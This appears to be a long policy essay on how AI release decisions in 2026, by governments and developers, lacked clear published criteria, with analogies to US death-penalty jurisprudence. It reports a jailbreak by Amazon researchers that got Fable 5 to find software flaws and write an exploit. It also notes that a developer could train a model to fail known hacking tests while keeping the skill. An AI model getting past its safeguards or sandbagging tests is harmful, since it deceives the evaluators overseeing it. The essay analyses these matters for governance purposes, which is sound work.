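A criterion may also be vague enough to support whatever decision the decider wants. "Adequate safeguards" or "acceptable risk" could describe almost any release, much as "vile" could describe almost any murder. A drafter can test the wording by giving the same evidence to several people separately and seeing whether they reach the same answer. If a reviewer has settled on a narrower meaning, the people making the next decision need to be given it, which did not happen for the jurors in Godfrey.

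Finally, a reviewer may approve everything, or may object only to faults of procedure. The history of capital appeals suggests recording how often a reviewer objects and on what grounds. An unbroken run of approvals proves little on its own, because the decisions might all have been good, but it is strong evidence of inadequate review if one of the approved cases plainly failed the written standard, as Godfrey's did.

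## AI release decisions made without a published standard in 2026

The Justices who struck down capital sentencing in *Furman* objected that it lacked standards and that its results showed no pattern. In 2026, AI companies and the US government also made a series of release decisions largely without published standards. It is much harder to tell whether those decisions were inconsistent as well, partly because the government has kept its evidence and rules secret.

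### Mythos, Fable and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and chose not to release it widely. The announcement prompted the White House to act, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Federal Register published it three days later.

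The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

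The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in Section 3(c) only stops officials from using that section to create a licence requirement. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and under a third, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)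 reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without an export licence. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

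Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Journalists who saw copies gave different accounts of it. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) helps to reconcile the two accounts. Lutnick invoked an export rule about "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the concern.

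A published standard of a sort therefore existed, but a developer can learn little more from "unacceptable risk" than Godfrey's jurors could from "outrageously or wantonly vile". Applying the rule to AI was also new. The Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely, without transferring its code, was not an export. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

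The facts behind the order emerged later, mostly from Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

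Anthropic negotiated with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

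In exchange, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick could restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". The closest thing to an appeal was a lawsuit in which one of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, argued that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

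### A preview at the government's request

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

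OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who was taking part, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) described tighter control in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reporting that the government had to clear customers first. Nobody published the criteria for choosing the customers.

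OpenAI's safety framework did not settle the question either. The strongest version of the model, Sol, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below its "Cyber Critical" threshold. The company still gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

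On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026), and launched the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided timing and scope.

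If that is right, the government made no decision that anyone could appeal, however much pressure officials applied. The lead opinion in *Woodson* objected to automatic death sentences partly because they similarly hid discretion from review.

### The secret framework and the November pause

Officials completed the review framework by the August deadline but declined to publish it, although the order classified only the test and its threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official said the White House did not have to share a document widely just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

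The next day, people briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Various officials carry out the review instead of a single office.

Anthropic made the last decision itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026). Existing models remain available.

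Amodei also delayed training of the next model until January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he said he could extend that delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress. In both cases the company will judge for itself when it has done enough. Without a stated level for "better" filters, Anthropic could end the pause whenever it liked, and an outside reviewer would have no basis for disagreeing.

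| Decision | Who decided | Criterion published beforehand | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: hold back Mythos | Anthropic | None cited | Hacking ability | None |
| 9 June: release Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 narrowly | Anthropic, after government testing | None cited | Detailed, public | None |
| 12 June: export controls on both | Commerce Secretary | "Unacceptable risk" in export rules | General, private | Customer's lawsuit |
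| 26 June: limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at White House request | None for the request | Brief, public | None |
| 8–9 July: launch GPT-5.6 broadly | OpenAI; government's role disputed | None for government clearance | None from government | No acknowledged decision |
| August: keep the framework secret | White House | Not applicable | Security; framework still changing | None under the order |
| 30 November: pause general release | Anthropic | None cited | Safeguards must catch up | None |

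Under a rule modeled on Georgia's, Anthropic would need a written finding to release Fable, but not to hold back Mythos or to pause. Ending the pause, however, will be a decision to release, so it would also require a written finding.

### Were like cases treated differently?

To show the kind of arbitrariness Justices Stewart and White described, a critic needs cases that were alike in relevant ways but had different outcomes. The best candidates are Fable 5 and the other models that could do what Fable did in the Amazon report. The June order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, both of which Anthropic had tested. If Lutnick acted only because of the abilities Amazon's researchers demonstrated, he treated similar cases differently.

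He may have had a better reason. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A gap in Fable's safeguards could therefore be more worrying than the same gap in a weaker model's, since a slightly better technique might unlock much more dangerous help. Anthropic replies that the Amazon technique unlocked nothing special, and reports that CAISI's researchers thought both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But Anthropic ran those tests, and the account of CAISI's view is also its own. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the government's evidence.

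GPT-5.6 is a second possible comparison. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's model, on a test of exploiting software flaws. Yet Anthropic received an order with a threat of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request and ran a 13-day preview. The cases differ, though, because the public was already using Fable when the government learned of a specific jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and agreed to what officials asked.

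Just Security noted speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. That history is a good reason to ask for an explanation, but it does not prove why Lutnick acted. Baldus and his colleagues could compare a large body of Georgia murder cases, but there are only a few AI release decisions, and some of the facts that would show whether they were alike are secret.

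The treatment of open models is a clearer anomaly because it is a general rule. The framework reportedly excludes models whose weights the developer publishes, although nobody can reverse those releases. Of two equally capable models, only the one the developer could still withdraw would be reviewed. Officials may have had reasons for this, such as protecting open development, and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

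### Security, speed and licensing without rules

Serious arguments support some secrecy. A developer that knew exactly which hacking tasks the government tested could train a model to fail them while keeping most of the underlying skill. A private preview may also let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments get access. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that this was the administration's reason for staggering the release.

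Speed matters as well, because attackers could use a serious jailbreak long before officials finished a public hearing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though strongly critical, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

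These arguments justify only some of the government's secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives a precedent from export control, where for decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without revealing the test. An emergency also does not explain why a framework that officials took two months to write was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it.

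More broadly, critics charge that the government now runs a licensing system without rules. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the administration decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It warns that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested. The White House replies that participation is voluntary and that companies make the final decision.

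For Fable and Mythos, the charge is close to literally true, since Lutnick required a licence for every foreign user, which in practice closed both models to everyone. For GPT-5.6, it depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Officials had shown two weeks earlier that they could force a rival's model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that the request was optional. But OpenAI never refused, so we can't know, and it may also have wanted a cautious launch. An openly enacted licensing law, which some bills in Congress come close to, would at least let a developer see the conditions and contest a denied licence.

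The secrecy also helps the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big companies had read the framework, but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer may therefore finish training an expensive model without knowing whether the government will expect to review it.

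## Written release criteria and how far they limit the decision

The US government keeps its review framework secret, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have published theirs. Published criteria may still do little to limit a decision. Arizona's list of aggravating circumstances for the death penalty was public and detailed, but it excluded almost nobody.

A written criterion limits a release decision more if it excludes some models that the developer might want to release, and if two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same finding. It also limits the decision more if the finding binds the person who decides, and if that person cannot rewrite the criterion once it would prevent a release.

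### Four forms of criterion

The most familiar kind of release criterion ties a capability threshold to named safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed a package of protections against misuse and theft called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had to show that the protections were adequate, and it promised to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not.

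A developer can instead promise to make an argument for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. At that threshold, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy lists measures that the argument will probably involve, but the developer chooses the evidence. Similarly, under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a model that reached one of the critical capability levels could go on general release only after a company body had judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

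The third form is a ceiling on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's duties under Californian and European law, sets one. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", then "the model is not deployed" unless further measures reduce it enough. OpenAI defines a severe risk as any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Those figures specify the size of the harm, but not how probable it may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

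Finally, a developer can weigh risk against benefit. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has committed to explain in it "whether, and if so why" it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". This is the most flexible form of criterion, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk, and the developer estimates both.

These forms overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older voluntary document that the company keeps alongside the new one, looks like a set of thresholds tied to safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels: High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open "unprecedented" new ones. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it. The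 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not stated what level of assurance the safeguards must provide, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because if the required safeguards are whatever suffices, the threshold only determines when the company starts thinking about acceptable risk.

### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Version 2.2 was the last edition of Anthropic's policy with fixed commitments about future models. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and another for what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic had previously combined the two. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

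Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found it "overly rigid" to list controls for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a response to more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

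The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal view, predicted that some readers would be upset to see the "hard commitments" go, but pointed out that they had never been as hard as they looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that a company would break in practice. But it worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

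GovAI's point about honesty resembles the practical argument in *Woodson* that mandatory sentences only hid the jurors' discretion. If a company must halt a release when it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it has a motive to find that the model falls just short.

One case suggests how that pressure might work. Version 2.2 required a detailed case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Nothing suggests bad faith, and Anthropic did the work anyway by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. But an outsider had no good way to check the finding, and version 3.4 no longer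 contains the threshold.

*Woodson* supports only part of what Anthropic did, because the lead opinion called for reviewable standards in place of an automatic outcome. Anthropic could have dropped the automatic halt but kept a duty to make a written finding before each major release. It partly did this, since it must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but most of the demanding criteria became recommendations.

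### Which models would a criterion stop?

A threshold tied to safeguards rarely excludes a model outright, because the developer can always add safeguards and try again. It excludes a combination of dangerous capability and weak safeguards, such as a model that can help with weapons and is easy to jailbreak. Its strictness therefore depends mostly on how good the safeguards must be. Anthropic expected version 2.2 to cause little disruption. It promised to withdraw a model and even delete its weights in the worst case, but added that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

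That version came close to ruling out publishing the weights of a model above the weapons threshold. Before deploying such a model, Anthropic had to show by red-teaming (having people attack the safeguards) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It noted in a footnote that such tests might be impossible to pass if it published the weights, since anyone could then train the safeguards away. A reviewer could apply that part of the policy without much difficulty.

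Under its first framework, from February 2025, Meta would not release a model whose risk it rated high, and would stop developing one whose risk it rated critical, unless mitigations brought the risk down. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the existence of a comparable rival model could rule out that rating.

In June, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, Astra. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this within a day of reaching the conclusion. Versions of Astra have since been released to the public, so a possible finding at the highest level did not permanently prevent release. Whether that reflects good safeguards or a lenient criterion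 depends on what OpenAI had to show before release, which the word "sufficiently" does not specify.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is harder for a model to fail. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. That is a real minimum, and it is relatively easy to check because a new system can be compared with an existing one. Above that minimum, the policy has few requirements that a model could fail. Anthropic would delay a model in some situations that depend on its rivals, e.g., if it had clear evidence of a significant lead. Otherwise it commits only to "strongly consider pausing" to improve safety.

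A broader survey suggests that this is common. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a level of capability at which it would pause development. The scores measure the documents, not how carefully the companies behave, and practices from mature industries are a demanding standard for a young one. Still, a reader would need the missing limits to say in advance that a particular model could not be released.

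### One threshold, several readings

Several assessors applied Anthropic's threshold for automated research to much the same facts in the autumn of 2026, so their findings are an unusually good test of whether assessors agree.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice a baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

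The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its August Risk Report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version with more data and calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the baseline in the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. No current measurement of AI progress could reliably detect that difference. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of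 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

Anthropic found that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the threshold had probably been passed already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment and saw only the public version. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's finding. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

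The criterion contains a number, three conditions and a worked example, yet informed readers still disagreed. They had to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, how much of the difference to credit to automation, and what to expect next. A precise figure does not make a finding repeatable if people have to make a chain of judgments to reach it.

Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, CB-2, concerns models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists able to develop new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In a later exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biological projects, and graders gave none of the resulting reports more than 3 out of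 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 and thought that such assessments usually led to good decisions, but called them "a function of vibes" and asked what higher score would have changed the answer. Anthropic could address much of this complaint by naming that score before it runs the test.

When assessors disagree, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI still does something similar, which is why it acted on Astra without direct proof. A rule of this kind would have settled the argument over automated research in August, because METR considers it plausible that the threshold was crossed, and nobody has ruled that out. The drawback is that the developer must sometimes install safeguards that a model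 does not need.

An obligation to make a "strong argument" has the same weakness to a greater degree. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low, though Anthropic evidently thought it did. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

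### A finding with few consequences

In its card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the automated-research threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its share offering, the company stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the card's judgment was only about that model. The policy allows a finding based on expectation. This is reasonable because by the time benchmarks reveal an acceleration, the research that caused it is already over.

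Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent was a threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the scaling of AI. Before training or deploying a model that reached it, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Version 3.4 only recommends that level of security for the industry. Anthropic's own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports subject to outside review. Anthropic has not made release conditional on finishing these tasks, though they are substantial and the review could embarrass the company.

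The comparison is not exact, because the two thresholds are defined differently and a finding about future models might not have stopped any existing model under the old rules. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models. The pause was stricter than anything the finding required, but Anthropic cited no published criterion for it.

OpenAI words its ceiling more firmly than a promise to consider the matter. A model above acceptable risk "is not deployed". The company has discretion earlier, when it uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It must also document why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Those conditions give a reviewer specific facts to watch for after release.

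### Nine versions in under three years

Georgia's jurors could interpret the phrase "outrageously or wantonly vile" broadly, but they could not amend the statute. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to keep the company to its public mission.

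Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes came soon after the old wording had become inconvenient. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It reported the lapse and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, eight days before it launched its first model under the ASL-3 standard, it excluded more kinds of insider from the potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It redefined the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date for which METR assessed it. The July change clarified that the threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

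Each change came with a reason, and several of the reasons are convincing. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and few people who have read the arguments about it would disagree. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave the trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. It also publishes the old versions and a log of changes, and this criticism depends on them. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August begins by explaining that the thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons had changed since the previous report. Readers who want to know whether the models became more dangerous in the six months between the reports must first work out how much the thresholds changed.

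OpenAI has also changed what it measures. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and said it would address that risk through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. The newer governance framework includes a related category, harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has set no levels for the category.

A ban on revising release criteria would be foolish in a field that changes this fast. Revisions can raise the suspicion that a developer made them to let a particular model pass. The developer could avoid most of that suspicion, and still correct bad criteria, by applying new wording only to models it has not begun to test and by reporting the current model's result under both versions.

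### Rules, standards and how often a case recurs

Lawyers call the two ends of this range rules and standards. In the best-known account of the choice, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when somebody works out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature decides what speed is allowed before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what speed was excessive for the road and weather.

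Rules take more work to write than standards because the author has to investigate situations that may never arise. Standards take more work to use, since people have to guess what a court would think and courts have to decide each case afresh. A rule is therefore worth writing for situations that recur often and in much the same form, while a standard takes less work overall if cases are rare or very different from one another.

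A detailed rule can be worth writing for the parts of a release decision that recur often. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and for each it had to ask whether users could get past the safeguards. The companies have a stronger case for flexibility when a decision is rare or new, since frontier releases are few and each model can do things that the last one could not. A company may cross the threshold for automated research only once, and a detailed rule for that event would probably be wrong by the time it mattered.

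Kaplow's argument also assumes that a court or an agency gives the standard its content, and that other people can learn from its decisions. Those decisions gradually make the standard more like a rule. The Georgia court narrowed "great risk of death to more than one person" in this way, case by case. No court or agency has done the same for "strong argument" and "acceptable risk." The developer decides what these phrases mean each time, and if it publishes only its conclusion, the next decision starts from the same vague wording.

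### Redrafting one clause

OpenAI's limit on remaining risk is a good clause to try to improve because it already forbids some deployments. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". A reviewer could ask whether OpenAI had considered if the risk was acceptable or the measures sufficient, but could hardly show that its judgment was wrong.

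A computer can usually check whether a hacking attack works, so a reviewer could test a release criterion like the one below. The numbers are only illustrations.

> OpenAI will not offer the public a model at Tier 2 or above for cyber offence until a named officer signs a finding that (a) testers who did not build the safeguards spent at least 1,000 hours trying to make the release version complete 100 hacking tasks from a sealed set; (b) no single technique worked on more than five of those tasks; and (c) the testers repeated every successful technique after the last change to the safeguards. The officer will attach the test log.

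Tier 2 in OpenAI's framework is the level at which a model gives small organisations substantial help with cyberattacks, e.g., by automating them end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. The redraft excludes any model that a single technique can unlock for six or more of the tasks, including some that a company might want to release. Two reviewers with the log should usually agree on whether a model passed. The finding is binding because OpenAI cannot release the model publicly without it. OpenAI could still rewrite the clause, but everyone would notice a change from "five" to "fifteen".

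Anthropic has shown that a developer can work to a target of this sort. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had named the comparison in advance.

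However, the redraft narrows the clause from every way a model might cause severe harm to a set of 100 tasks. A model can still pass if its most dangerous use is not in the set. Fable 5 would probably have passed a test like this before its launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past its safeguards.

The pass mark is also arbitrary. Nobody knows how much damage a technique that works on five tasks would cause, or whether a sixth task makes any difference. Anthropic declined to fix a pass mark in version 2.2 because the right one would depend on how well the company monitored use and how quickly it could repair a breach. The redraft's pass mark depends on neither, so it would allow a model with no monitoring that met it and block a model with excellent monitoring that failed on one task too many.

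More testing does not remove the difficulty. If testers made 300 attempts at random and every one failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. But real attackers, instead of choosing at random, keep searching until something works and then share it. A fixed number of testing hours will also become a weaker test as automated attackers improve. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2024 for removing specific test methods from its policy. A developer that knows which type of task will be tested can also train its safeguards against that type and neglect the rest.

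OpenAI could keep most of both versions by following Georgia's statute, under which a proved aggravating circumstance allowed a death sentence but never required one. It could require the signed finding before release and keep the general clause about acceptable risk as a further ground for refusal. A model that failed the test could not be released, and one that passed might still stay in preview because its monitoring was poor or because someone had thought of a danger outside the 100 tasks.

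## The findings and evidence a reviewer needs

Georgia's two requirements depended on each other. The plurality in *Gregg* wrote that where the sentencer must specify the factors it relied on, "the further safeguard of meaningful appellate review is available." Appellate judges can then check whether the evidence supports those factors.

The jury's written finding in Godfrey v. Georgia was not enough on its own. It stated the aggravating circumstance in very vague words, and the Justices could see what was wrong because they also had the trial record. A reviewer therefore needs both a finding specific enough to be proved wrong and the evidence to test it.

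For an AI release, the equivalent would be a signed statement that a particular model met a particular criterion, with the evidence attached. Developers usually spread this information over several documents that they wrote for other purposes.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers normally release a new model with a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers weapons, hacking, automated research, ordinary misuse and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intended). Parts of it come close to what a reviewer needs. For example, Anthropic found that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it named the safeguards it kept in place as a result.

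The card is less useful as a record of the decision to release. Anthropic's policy puts the explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks in a separate Risk Report, and someone who first sees the card on launch day cannot object before the launch.

A Risk Report describes the company's whole position on a given date. Anthropic's policy requires it to cover the dangers considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and any notable lapses since the last report. It must also discuss whether past decisions to use powerful new models internally still appear reasonable.

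These reports are published on set dates rather than with each release. The August report came out on the 14th and described the position as of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Fable 5 had been released to the public on 9 June, more than nine weeks before the report came out. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but that analysis can also come after the release. In February, Anthropic planned to publish its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch".

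The August report also does not list hacking as a main category of risk, which Zvi Mowshowitz found odd (*Anthropic Risk Report*). Hacking ability was the reason for most of the year's disputed release decisions, so anyone reviewing them would have to rely mainly on the system cards.

A safety case should exist before the decision, because its purpose is to persuade somebody that the system is safe enough to use. It has the clearest reasoning of the three documents, but it is more like a lawyer's brief than a judge's opinion, because its author argues for a conclusion and discusses contrary evidence mostly to answer it. It can also omit dangers its author did not think of, and a developer may keep the whole document private.

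Anthropic publishes more than most of its rivals. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade for information sharing, a B+, while six of the nine got D+ or lower.

### One claim from evidence to conclusion

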